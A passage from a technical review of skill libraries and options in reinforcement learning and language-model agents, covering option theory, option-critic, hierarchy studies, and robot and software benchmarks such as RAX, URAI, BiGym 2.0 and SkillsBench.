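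*V\*_O*(*s*) = max over *o* in *O* of [ *r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*) *V\*_O*(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all states *s′*, and the maximum over the options that can start in *s*. So the value of a state is the reward from its best option plus the value of the state where that option ends.

### Why options can't beat primitive actions

Let *V\**(*s*) be the best value an agent can get when it is free to choose any primitive action at every step. Then for every state,

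*V\*_O*(*s*) ≤ *V\**(*s*)

While an option runs, its policy picks one primitive action at a time. An agent with raw control could pick the same actions and collect the same rewards, so options can't achieve anything that raw control can't. An option's choices may depend on what has happened since it started, but in a Markov decision process this memory doesn't raise the best possible value. If *O* contains all the primitive actions, the best possible value is the same with options as with raw control, because the agent can always ignore the longer options.

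Saving a combination of older options as a new option also leaves *V\*_O* unchanged, just as saving the +9 move added nothing on the number line.

The inequality also holds for rewards that nobody wants the agent to earn. Suppose lighting the stove gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. *V\*_O* then measures how well an agent could light the stove with its library if it tried. Saving a combination of existing skills doesn't raise this value. But if the agent keeps its raw actions beside the library, *V\*_O* equals *V\** for this reward too, so the library does nothing to prevent the agent from lighting the stove.

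### Out of reach or hard to find

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the benefits of options with a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent moves one cell at a time, and a third of its moves go in the wrong direction. It also has eight options, two for each room, each of which takes it from anywhere in the room to one of the hallways leading out.

When the goal was in a hallway, planning with single moves spread accurate values outward from the goal by one cell per round, so after two rounds most of the grid still had a value of zero. Planning with the hallway options found the best plan from every cell within two rounds.

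Sutton and colleagues then put the goal in the middle of a room. No hallway option ends there, so planning with those options alone could never solve the task completely. A learning agent restricted to them sometimes reached the goal, but only by chance while moving between hallways. When planning used both single moves and hallway options, values spread slowly from the goal for two rounds until they reached the nearest hallway, then spread room by room. By the fourth round, the values were nearly correct everywhere, whereas single moves alone would have covered only the cells within three steps of the goal.

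An agent with a limited library can fail because no combination of its skills reaches the goal, or because it doesn't find a combination that does. For example, new combinations of hallway options could help an agent cross a building, but none would make it stop in the middle of a room.

Extra options can also slow planning by making the search harder. Sutton and colleagues mention a related "utility problem" that researchers had already found in systems with too many stored routines.

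### How much a fixed set of options can cost

If an agent gives up its primitive actions, how far below *V\** can it fall? Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, proved several limits on this loss. The simplest one has four assumptions:

- The problem has a finite number of states and actions.
- Somebody has sorted the states into groups, for example by room.
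- Each option belongs to one group. It can start anywhere in the group and stops as soon as the agent leaves.
- Every group has at least one option that is nearly as good as the best possible behaviour there. From any state in the group, using it costs at most ε in value, supposing that the agent acts perfectly after leaving.

Under these assumptions, the best policy over the options loses at most

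ε / (1 − γ)

from any starting state. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.02. The agent then loses at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. The formula adds up a loss of 0.02 now, 0.9 × 0.02 one step later and so on, as if the agent had to choose a new option at every step. If each option ran for at least ten steps, the same sum would come to only about 0.03, counted from the start of an option. With γ at 0.99, the general limit rises to 2, which is more than the goal is worth and so guarantees nothing.

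Abel and colleagues also proved that if a set of such options keeps the total loss to at most η everywhere, then it must give the agent an option within η of the best one in every state. So if a robot has only bad skills near the stove, no arrangement of its excellent skills for the rest of the kitchen will make it near-optimal at the stove.

In an experiment on a custom four-room grid, a standard learning method given one nearly optimal option per room found a good policy even on its smallest budget of 100 samples. With randomly chosen options, it failed even with a million samples, because no good policy could be built from those options. When each room had more good options, the method did worse on the same budget, though it approached the best policy as the budget grew.

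In practice, ε is hard to know because finding it requires knowing how well the best behaviour would do. Abel (2020), in a blog post also called *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, accepts that the results depend on useful knowledge of the environment, which an agent building its own skills usually doesn't have yet. The bound is more useful for explaining why a library works than for helping a developer choose which skills to put in it.

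### Stopping a skill early

So far, the agent has had to run each option until the option stops by itself. An agent that may interrupt its options can do better without learning any new ones.

Suppose the agent follows a policy μ over its options and is halfway through option *o*. Let *Q^μ*(*s*, *o*) be the value of carrying on with *o* from the current state, and *V^μ*(*s*) the value of stopping and choosing again. The interruption theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved, covers an agent that stops whenever

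*Q^μ*(*s*, *o*) < *V^μ*(*s*)

Such an agent does at least as well from every state as one that never interrupts, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of meeting this condition. If the agent interrupts once and then returns to its old policy, nothing changes before the interruption, and at that moment it exchanges a lower expected value for a higher one. The same argument applies to each later interruption.

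In one example, an agent had to cross an open space using seven options, each of which headed straight for a landmark. Going from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. When the agent could interrupt an option before reaching its landmark, it cut the corners and needed 474. The best route with primitive actions took 425, so interruption recovered almost three quarters of the difference with very little extra computation. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the values, however, and with poor estimates it might abandon a skill that was working.

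Vetting is also harder if an agent can interrupt its skills. On the number line, an agent that could stop its +3 move partway would reach every whole number, including the forbidden 5, without any new primitive. A skill for carrying a hot pot to the table may be safe when it runs to the end, but an interruption could leave the robot holding the pot over somebody's lap. Testing only complete runs would miss these states. A library's closure therefore depends on both its skills and whether the agent may stop them early.

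### Learning options from reward

Sutton and colleagues wrote most of their options by hand. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, introduced a way to learn them from the reward for the task itself. Designers choose the number of options but don't say what any of them should do. After each step, the system makes three adjustments:

1. The critic, which estimates values, updates its estimates using the latest reward.
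2. The policy of the running option shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.
3. The option's probability of stopping changes according to its *advantage* in the new state, *A*(*s′*, *o*) = *Q*(*s′*, *o*) − *V*(*s′*). If carrying on is worth more than choosing again, stopping becomes less likely. If it is worth less, stopping becomes more likely.

These adjustments follow the gradient of the expected reward, the direction of change that increases it fastest. The last one is a gradual version of the interruption rule.

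In a four-room grid, the agent learned options that ended near the doorways, without being told that doorways mattered. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, it recovered faster than agents using only primitive actions. With eight options, the method also beat DQN, an early deep-learning agent with no options, on three of four Atari games.

Without a correction, though, the method tends to shrink its options toward single actions. If the agent always picks the best option, *V*(*s′*) is the value of that option, so no option can have an advantage above zero. The gradient can then make an option more likely to stop but never less likely. Whenever a small error in the estimates makes another option look better, the running option becomes a little shorter, and nothing lengthens it again. Bacon and colleagues write that this shrinking is to be expected, since primitive actions are in theory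 enough to solve the task. They countered it by adding 0.01 to the advantage.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justified this correction on the grounds that choosing takes time and computing power. They penalised the agent by η each time it switched options. The advantage in the stopping rule becomes *A* + η, so the gradient makes stopping more likely only when choosing again would gain more than η. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ at 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs the full η, while one that continues nine times out of ten incurs about a ninth of that.

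Without the cost, the probability of stopping rose quickly to 100%, so every option lasted one step. With the cost, options in the maze game Amidar lasted a long time and mostly ended at intersections, where the agent had a decision to make. The cost also improved scores, up to a point.

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no switching cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
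| Options, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Options, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| A3C, no options | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

A3C, which uses no options, still scored higher on three of the four games than the agent Harb and colleagues built on it. The comparison is only a rough one because A3C's developers started the games from different positions.

Learned options can also collapse in the opposite way, when one option takes over. In option-critic, every option can start anywhere and use any primitive action, so a single option could learn the whole task. An option that gets ahead early runs for longer, which gives it more training and can put it further ahead. Setting the switching penalty η too high makes this worse, because once η exceeds any possible gain from switching, the agent gains nothing by leaving its first option. Designers have to find a penalty between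 these extremes, and Harb and colleagues found that the right size depends on how large a game's rewards are.

Reward alone therefore gives an agent no reason to keep a library. Something else has to justify one, such as the benefit of making fewer decisions. For an agent built on a language model, each new decision means another paid call to the model. People may also want longer skills because, as Harb and colleagues point out, they make an agent's behaviour easier to interpret.

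### Raw actions during training

An agent needs raw actions to learn an option, even though the finished option may look like a safe, self-contained skill. Option-critic improves an option by adjusting the probabilities of the raw actions within it, so the agent has to be able to try those actions. Sutton and colleagues' method can learn the values of options without ever selecting them, but their proof that it finds the right values holds only if the agent tries every raw action in every state again and again.

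Developers can freeze the options after training and withdraw the raw actions, much as Ge and colleagues froze their robot tools. The agent is then limited to *V\*_O* for the frozen set, but that set may include behaviour that no combination of the original vetted skills could have produced. Training also has to happen where exploratory actions can't do damage, which is one reason robots that train missing controllers do so in simulation.

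### Why hierarchy helps

If options can't raise the best possible value, their practical benefits must come from learning. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigates which part of learning benefits. In its four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. The hierarchical agents had a high-level policy that gave a new instruction every ten steps and a low-level policy that moved the joints to carry it out. These agents did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

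One explanation was that high-level instructions are easier to learn from than joint movements. To test it, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on data that included 30% from the hierarchical agent's experience. When rewards were added up over a few steps at a time, this agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one, though slightly worse in one maze. So it could learn the task from joint movements once it had seen useful experience.

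The remaining possible explanation for the hierarchical agents' success was better exploration. A robot that makes random joint movements mostly twitches in place, while one that heads for a random location gets somewhere new. Nachum and colleagues built two kinds of agent that explored in a similar way without a hierarchy. One alternated between a policy for earning rewards and another for reaching random locations. The other switched at random between five policies, all for earning rewards. Each kind matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks.

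Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit on these tasks came from better exploration. This fits the theory well, since exploration is how an agent finds behaviour that was already possible. But they tested only a few designs and didn't study whether skills learned for one task help with another, which a growing library largely assumes.

More recent work defines the aims of options more broadly. *Option discovery* is the problem of having an algorithm construct the options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical methods, lists purposes for it that include exploration, task performance, diverse behaviour and transfer between tasks.

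The strongest new evidence comes from *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), which tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten especially difficult games. Wayfarer learns from the screen which features of its situation change slowly as it plays. Such features tend to distinguish regions with few connections between them, like rooms joined by a single door. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one option that increases it and another that decreases it, so the options move the agent between regions. The options end with a fixed probability at each step, not a learned one, so they can't get shorter the way option-critic's do.

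In the game Private Eye, one option learned to reach an important item, which would take about 600 correct decisions with primitive actions. Options from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms the agent had never seen, where they climbed down ladders and avoided deadly skulls. Across the ten games, the full agent's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, but its mean score was 1.21 times as high. No version earned a positive score in Pitfall!, though Wayfarer had learned options for crossing some of the game's obstacles.

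Lintunen and Machado also tested a version that used options only to explore, as the explanation from Nachum and colleagues would suggest. It was competitive on the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. They think options also help the agent work out which decisions led to a reward, since a few long decisions are easier to judge than hundreds of short ones. But the exploration-only version also used a different method for choosing random actions, so the overall gap is weaker evidence for this than it appears. When both versions used that method, learning the values of options seemed to help only slightly. Exploration still looks like the main benefit, though the transfer to unseen rooms is also encouraging.

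Transfer depends on learning the right kind of option. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) criticise methods whose options aim to reproduce every detail of a situation. Such options work only in narrow circumstances, so the agent needs more and more of them until it has too many to manage. Voyager's most specific skills have a similar weakness. The paper's method instead picks out a few relevant features for each goal, and the resulting options apply more widely and speed up exploration.

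Wayfarer keeps its primitive actions throughout. In Montezuma's Revenge, it relied heavily on options soon after entering a new room, then moved towards primitive actions as the room became familiar. Lintunen and Machado interpret this as the agent using options to find a rough solution, then refining it one action at a time. An agent restricted to a frozen library could also find the rough solution, but could refine it only as far as its options allow.

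## Performance on robots

In theory, an agent with raw control can do at least as well as one restricted to a library. Robot experiments show how often it does so in practice, with real models and limited time. None of the main experiments compares a growing library, raw control and an end-to-end policy using the same model and sensors, so any answer has to draw on several partial comparisons. The systems also differ in how low-level the skill writer's own access was, which affects what each result can show.

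### Taking away ready-made functions

CaP-Bench measures how much models depend on functions that people have written for them. Fu and colleagues had twelve models write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. They ran 100 trials of each task at every level of help:

- At the most helpful level, the models had high-level functions and exact object positions from the simulator.
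- At the next level, they kept those functions but had to locate objects from camera images.
- Below that, they had only the parts that make up the high-level functions, such as one that picks out an object in a picture and one that works out joint angles. The documentation included examples.
- At the lowest level, the examples were gone too.

Average success fell at each lower level. Programs also crashed more often at the lower levels, but this explains only part of the fall. At the lowest level, no model matched the programs that seven of the paper's authors had written with the same functions. That comparison favours the people, who could test and debug their programs, while each model had a single attempt.

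Feedback closed much of the gap between low-level and high-level functions. In further tests, the models could run a program, read its output and error messages, and write more code without resetting the scene, and most of them improved. Raw camera images led to worse results than text alone, but it helped to have a second model describe in words what had changed. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones. It could even match its results with high-level functions and the same feedback.

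A capable agent may therefore need fewer human-made functions if it can see what its code does and try again. However, the evidence for parity comes from one model, and "low-level" here is still higher-level than raw control, because the agents called motion planners and joint-angle solvers instead of issuing joint commands directly. Fu and colleagues extracted their nine-function library from successful programs written by agents with this same access.

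### Tools that one agent writes for another

In the Universal Robot-Agent Interface (URAI), Ge and colleagues freeze agent-written tools before another agent uses them. The programming agent can specify the gripper's path, angle and speed, and when it opens and closes. Software beneath the tools checks each path and turns it into joint movements. One pick-and-place tool covers the approach, grasp, transfer, release and retreat in a single call.

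Ge and colleagues tested four models on five RoboDojo tasks, with five episodes per task. Each model either called the frozen tools or controlled the robot directly by choosing one fingertip position at a time.

| Model | Direct control | Agent-written tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 60% |
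| All four | 18.0% | 53.0% |

The models could make much the same movements with direct control, so the tools probably added little to what was possible. They mainly made it easier to succeed within the limits on time and number of commands.

Much of the gap comes from one task, swapping two blocks, which the models completed in 19 of 20 episodes with the tools and in none without them. The tools for this task included a routine that combined placing a block on a pad with pressing a button, so they already contained part of the solution. On the other four tasks, the success rate was 42.5% with the tools and 22.5% without them.

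In another test, good tools gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 no overall benefit when the models had to plan everything in advance. The models inspected the scene and then wrote one program that called the tools. The program could react to what the tools returned, but the models couldn't step in while it ran. Their average success rate was 24%, the same as with direct control. It was 56% when they chose each call after seeing the result of the last.

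In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra write short pieces of Python during an episode and look at the results between them. The agent composed its own routines from a fixed library of functions that the researchers supplied, some of which were trained policies. Across 700 simulated task instances, it succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 63.1% when it called the same functions one by one. In one kitchen episode, the robot dropped the moka pot with both methods, but the agent recovered only when it was writing code. It calculated the tilt of the lid, turned the pot upright and set its base over the burner.

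On RoboDojo, Si and colleagues replaced the trained policies with a small library of geometric functions they wrote themselves. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded 51.6% of the time, 2.3 times its rate when it moved the grippers directly. A modest library and the freedom to write code seem to help a lot, regardless of who writes the library.

The URAI experiment has clear limits. Five episodes are too few to judge any single task. One of the authors steered the programming agent in ordinary language, and nobody measured how much time or money the tool writing took. For folding clothes, the agent revised its pick-and-place tool seven times under this guidance. The four models still folded the garment in only 3 of 20 episodes, mostly because they chose bad places to pinch the cloth. When a person chose the places instead, the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5 episodes.

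A person operating the tools succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes across all five tasks, so the tools allowed far more success than the models achieved with them. Because Ge and colleagues froze the tools before testing, the results don't show how well a library that changes during use would perform.

### What a growing library adds

*ASPIRE*, whose agent saves the fixes it makes to robot programs, comes closer to testing growth. In one task, the robot had to fetch a radio from a table, but the motion planner kept rejecting the position it was meant to drive to. The agent found that this position was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the planner allowed no movement. It changed the program to try other directions and saved the fix for similar rejections. Most skills in the library are notes like this, describing how to recognise a failure and respond to it, sometimes with a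 sketch of the code.

The experiment tested whether the notes helped on new tasks, using libraries built from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one program for each of 20 longer tasks it had not practised, with no chance to debug. Average success rose from 4.7% with an empty library to 30.5% with the largest. The agent had the same fixed set of functions throughout, so the whole gain came from programs that were already possible without the notes.

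On one of the long tasks, success fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90. Older notes may have become redundant or misleading, since the system checks a skill only when it enters the library. The drop may also be bad luck, because the agent wrote only one program per task for each library, and a single poor program would lower the success rate across all its trials. The average hides such losses, which would matter to anyone relying on the affected task.

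The stronger the model, the less a skill library can raise its success rate. Claude Opus 5.5, starting with an empty library but able to debug its programs, succeeded 99% of the time on ten LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. A library could still have reduced the debugging effort, but it could hardly have improved the success rate.

Two teams tested Claude Opus 5 on LIBERO-PRO's multi-step tasks, which allows a rough comparison with raw control. ASPIRE succeeded 74.6% of the time, close to the 72.5% that OpenRUA had reached with raw control and no library. ASPIRE's rate rose to 82.2% after it returned to debug five low-scoring tasks with its complete library. ASPIRE had practised each task in other layouts beforehand, whereas OpenRUA's agent started every attempt fresh.

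The difference was larger for *HexaShell* (2026), a system for robot coding agents, which succeeded in 96.7% of LIBERO-PRO episodes with skills and 78.3% without. The two conditions used different starting positions, so the 18-point gap only approximately measures what the skills contributed.

Saved skills helped more on a physical two-armed robot. ASPIRE's skills came from simulations of another robot, and GPT-5.5 had to adapt them to different control functions. With a relevant skill, it lifted a drink can in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without one, and used about a tenth as many tokens to reach its first success. It opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20 trials with a skill, but found no working program without one. It placed a bowl on a plate every time, with or without a skill. People chose the relevant skill for each task, so these trials don't show whether the agent would have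 found it in a large library.

A better model can also get more out of functions that haven't changed. One task was to put a book under a shelf that was too low for a gripper holding the book upright. Opus 4.6 never succeeded, and Opus 5 succeeded 2% of the time. Opus 5.5 succeeded 68% of the time by knocking the book flat and pushing it under. Anyone who had vetted the functions with the older models would have thought the robot couldn't reach that space.

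### Familiar tasks and changed tasks

End-to-end policies learn from demonstrations, so they should do best in the situations they were trained on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* by comparing such policies with RAX, a system in which a coding agent practises a task and writes a complete program for it.

On LIBERO, the standard set of tabletop tasks that LIBERO-PRO modifies, the agent could shift or turn the gripper in small steps and open or close it, but had no ready-made grasping function. It practised each task for up to 20 episodes, and its program then ran on unseen layouts without the model. The trained policies learned from 50 human demonstrations per task.

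| System | Standard tasks | Objects in changed positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a widely tested end-to-end policy | 96.9% | 20.8% |
| VPP2, the best trained policy in the comparison | 98.8% | 42.3% |
| RAX | 98.5% | 76.0% |
| RAX after up to 5 further practice episodes | 98.5% | 84.4% |

On familiar tasks, the programs written by the agent, RAX, performed about as well as the best trained policy. When objects swapped places, RAX did much better. Its programs measure where each object is and calculate a movement from that, while the policies seem to have learned movements that depended heavily on the usual layout.

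Better sensing may explain part of RAX's lead. RAX used depth measurements, whereas standard end-to-end policies work from colour images. When Huang and colleagues removed depth from RAX in tests on three RoboDojo tasks, its score fell by an average of 17.3 points. The lead was also uneven, since before its extra practice RAX scored only 51.2% on the longest tasks with moved objects.

The trained policies are also improving. VPP2, introduced in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), roughly doubled π0.5's result on moved objects. *RageVLA* (2026) presents a newer end-to-end policy designed for robustness on LIBERO, so the 42.3% may already be out of date.

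RAX gives more direct evidence for letting agents write robot programs than for having them build up skill libraries, because the agent began most of these tests with an empty workspace. Huang and colleagues did test reuse on a two-armed wheeled robot that had separately learned to move a chair, stack cups, carry a bucket and lift a box. It combined these skills to tidy a room. The bucket and box programs needed changes to only about 25 of more than 1,200 lines, while the chair and cup programs needed larger revisions. The researchers did not try the task without the library for comparison.

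On some robots, RAX's agent could command individual joints, including all sixteen in a robotic hand. It could not edit the software beneath its programs. On physical robots, that software rejected movements outside set limits for the joints and workspace. This arrangement is close to what supporters of an enforcement layer propose. It left the agent free enough to perform well, but it didn't prevent every accident. The robot's base hit a cabinet during a turn, and an unusual arm posture drove an elbow into a camera. The agent then wrote its own checks to avoid repeating these mistakes.

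### The instruction fault in LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO also changes the robot's task, and many published scores for end-to-end policies on these changed tasks are unreliable. Suppose the task changes from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. The new instruction is inside the task's file, but the benchmark's released evaluation code takes the instruction from the file's name, which still refers to the moka pot.

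The policy therefore receives the old instruction while the benchmark checks for the new result, so a policy that follows the instruction exactly moves the moka pot and fails. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

*Faster and Better?* (2026) retested an end-to-end policy after correcting the benchmark's bugs. Its success rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on changed tasks in the group that tests spatial relations, and from zero to 10.6% in the group that tests different objects. Scores for moved objects rose by at most 5 points. Those tests keep the original instruction, so the bugs don't undermine the comparison between RAX and VPP2.

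The correction does weaken some earlier claims. Fu and colleagues reported that their coding agent succeeded on 14% to 18% of changed tasks, depending on the task group, while three end-to-end policies scored 0% to 1%. The corrected 53.2% is well above their agent's 14% on spatial tasks. The newest agents do far better than theirs, so they probably still lead on changed tasks, but by less than the old scores suggest.

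Trained policies can fail even when given correct instructions. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, π0.5 received the right instruction for changed-object tasks but succeeded only 11.0% of the time. The tasks were possible, since a simple script that knew every object's exact position completed 90 of 100 attempts.

The fault can also make policies look better than they are. Another LIBERO-PRO test rewords the instruction without changing the task. If the policy receives the original wording, the test is the same as the ordinary benchmark and doesn't measure whether the policy understands the new words. *RageVLA* notes that nobody can determine which instructions were used for each entry on the public leaderboard, so correcting individual scores won't fix the old rankings.

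Even without those scores, programs have the better record when a task changes. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies, in which programs do better when the structure of a task changes and in several kinds of long or constrained work.

### Contact-heavy work

Programs have more trouble when a robot must keep its balance while handling objects. In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot in household scenes. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 60 human demonstrations of each task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each received one demonstration, practised in the simulator and wrote a program that then ran without them.

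The agents had nearly raw control of the robot. Their programs set the arm joints directly and commanded the body's walking speed and standing height, while a fixed controller kept the robot balanced. The agents had no skill library and no supplied software for calculating joint angles, and their camera images were only 84 pixels wide.

| Task | Fine-tuned π0.5 | GPT-6 Astra's programs | Claude Opus 5.5's programs |
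|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two targets at once | 58% | 89% | 78% |
| Lift a box onto a counter | 19% | 54% | 71% |
| Close a dishwasher | 79% | 100% | 33% |
| Move one plate | 65% | 14% | 20% |
| Move two plates | 68% | 16% | 15% |
| Load cups into a dishwasher | 92% | 21% | 28% |
| Average over nine tasks | 75% | 65% | 61% |

The fine-tuned policy had the best average because it was much better with plates and cups. The agents did better at reaching with both hands, where a program can guide each arm separately. They were also better at lifting the box, so contact alone doesn't explain their failures. An agent often solved a task in one practice session but not in the others.

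Better tools reduced this weakness. In separate runs on an earlier version of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra sharper images, camera measurements and software for calculating joint movements. Its average rose from 53% to 76%, and its success at loading cups rose from 32% to 85%, but its success at moving a single plate rose only from 39% to 41%. Much of the apparent difficulty with contact was therefore difficulty with geometry, though some difficulty with contact remained. The average cost per practice session also fell from $12.10 to $8.70, probably because the agent needed less trial and error.

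Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt part of the missing software by writing code to calculate joint angles in 24 of its 27 programs, usually with measurements it recalled from the robot's public description. A capable model may therefore be able to use lower-level operations to recreate a function that an interface leaves out. In this experiment, however, doing so gave Opus no overall advantage over GPT-6 Astra.

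RAX's programs showed a similar weakness in humanoid tests. They succeeded 89.8% of the time across seven tasks, compared with 81.9% for the best trained policy, but fell behind on the two tasks that combine walking with carrying. When the robot had to carry a hammer over a bar, RAX succeeded 56.7% of the time and the trained policy 65.0%.

Programs are better suited to slow, precise contact than to keeping balance, because the robot can stop between steps and measure again. On a physical arm, RAX's agent had to fit pegs into a transparent board with 0.1 millimetres of clearance. The camera measured the board poorly at close range, so the agent used the gripper as a probe. It lowered the closed fingers in steps of 1.5 millimetres until the force reading changed, and worked out the board's height and the table's slope from several such touches.

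ELEVATE handles faster contact by training controllers for the missing movements. Each new controller starts from positions the previous one can produce, so the robot can first learn to brace itself against a wall and then to use its arm from there. ELEVATE's programs issue instructions only ten times a second and leave faster adjustments to the controllers.

Liu and colleagues also tested the controllers on a physical four-legged robot. It fetched an object from a high rack in 18 of 20 trials and moved one from the floor to the rack in 16 of 20. These results are strong evidence that self-extension can beat a fixed library when the library lacks a necessary movement. They don't show an advantage over raw control, because the agent needed joint-level access in simulation to train the controllers, and the experiment didn't include an end-to-end policy for the whole task.

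A trained policy is still the safer choice for movements like carrying plates while walking, if someone can supply enough demonstrations. If not, an agent that can train a controller may do better than one that can only write programs.

### Speed

The largest practical advantage of a saved skill is that the model doesn't have to reason through each movement again. RAX's agent spent 72 minutes on reasoning and exploration the first time it successfully opened an air fryer, put a banana in the basket and closed the fryer. Its finished program needed 18 seconds of computation. The robot's movements took two and a half to three minutes each time, so almost all the time saved came from running without the model.

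Direct control can work well but slowly. In *CodeActionBench*, by Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), GPT-6 Astra, with limited motion commands and no ready-made skills, succeeded in 73.3% of 75 attempts at simulated tasks, but a typical attempt took about eight minutes. A trained policy produces actions much faster. The version of π0.5 in BiGym 2.0 outputs sixteen actions at a time, which cover about a third of a second of movement.

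Frozen tools fall in between, because the model still decides what to do after each one. With URAI, three of the four models finished episodes 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as with direct control. DeepSeek-V4-Flash saved only about 5% of its time. It made fewer movements but spent longer on everything else, including looking at the scene.

The time spent writing a skill also counts. On a simulated toast-making task, one RAX agent practised for 13.7 hours and produced a program that worked in half of the test scenes. Four agents working in parallel took 4.9 hours, and their program worked in 87.5% of the scenes. On a harder version of the task, the first success with the agent taking part needed 17 minutes of computation, while the finished program needed a few seconds. At that rate, the program would have to run about fifty times to save as much time as the single agent spent practising.

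For a job that comes up once, an agent with raw control may well finish before another agent has written and tested a skill. Writing a skill is worth the effort for a daily kitchen job, unless the kitchen changes so much that the agent has to start again.

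## Performance in software work

Most agents that work on computers already have a shell. Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, can run almost any command on the machine they are using. Installing a skill gives them extra advice and scripts. A skill library often replaces a robot's basic commands, but software agents usually keep theirs. Most tests of software skills therefore measure how much a library adds to raw control, and they can't show how an agent would do with the library alone.

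### Skills written without practice

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 86 tasks from 11 fields, including office work, finance, healthcare and programming. Each task comes with human-written skills and a script that checks the result. The February 2026 version reports 7,308 runs on 84 of the tasks, using seven pairings of a model with an agent program, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

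With the human-written skills, the average success rate rose by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to 41%. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, where models probably know more of the procedures from their training. Five of the pairings also wrote skills for themselves, and their success rate fell by 1.3 points on average. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved, by 1.4 points, while GPT-5.2 fell by 5.6.

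These agents were prompted to write down useful knowledge as skills before they started the task. They didn't practise or test anything first, so the skills could contain only information the model already had. Some were too vague to help, such as advice to use the data-processing library pandas without explaining how. Voyager, by contrast, stored a program only after trying it in the game.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later updated *SkillsBench* with newer models and a revised list of 87 tasks. Human-written skills helped all 18 pairings they tested, by 16.6 points on average. In one task, the agent had to build an Excel pivot table from population and income data. Without help, agents loaded the data but rarely created the table. A skill that explained the steps raised the success rate from 1.9% to 40.7%.

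Self-written skills did even worse than in the first version:

| Model and agent program | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Again the agents had no practice, because they were told to write skills and not to solve the task, which a fresh session then attempted. To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues checked twelve runs with Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In ten of them, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. An agent can't be misled by skills it doesn't read, so much of the 11-point fall with those two programs remains unexplained.

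Claude Code had to write the skill and solve the task in a single run, and writing the skill sometimes took up the whole run. In a task about converting a 3D model, the agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill. It saved the file only in a temporary folder, because it wasn't supposed to solve the task yet, and the run ended while it was still writing the skill.

Other skills did harm because the agent trusted them. One stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against that assumption, though the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too. The clearest success was also weak evidence for self-written skills, because that skill listed the faulty components of one particular web page and what the test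 would check. This made it closer to an answer key than to a procedure for later tasks.

Human-written skills also lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. But no pairing did worse overall, and GPT-5.5 still gained 16 to 20 points. This differs from the robot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it could act only through skills. The software agents kept their shell, so they could ignore a bad skill and write their own solution.

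### Practice with known scores

The agents in SkillsBench had no chance to find out whether their skills worked. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system that revises its library using practice tasks and their scores. One round goes like this:

1. For each practice task, SELM selects three skills from the library. It favours skills that match the task and have been useful before.
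2. The agent attempts the tasks, and the benchmark scores each attempt.
3. SELM updates a usefulness rating for each skill, moving it 40% of the way towards the average score on the tasks that used it. If a skill has a rating of 0.5 and all its tasks succeed, the rating rises to 0.7.
4. SELM picks out the attempts whose scores differ most from what the ratings predicted.
5. A language model analyses these attempts, one type of task at a time, and proposes changes to the library. It can add up to five skills, edit up to three, delete skills, or vote for or against them.
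6. The agent tries the changed library on a separate set of tasks. SELM keeps the changes only if the average score goes up.
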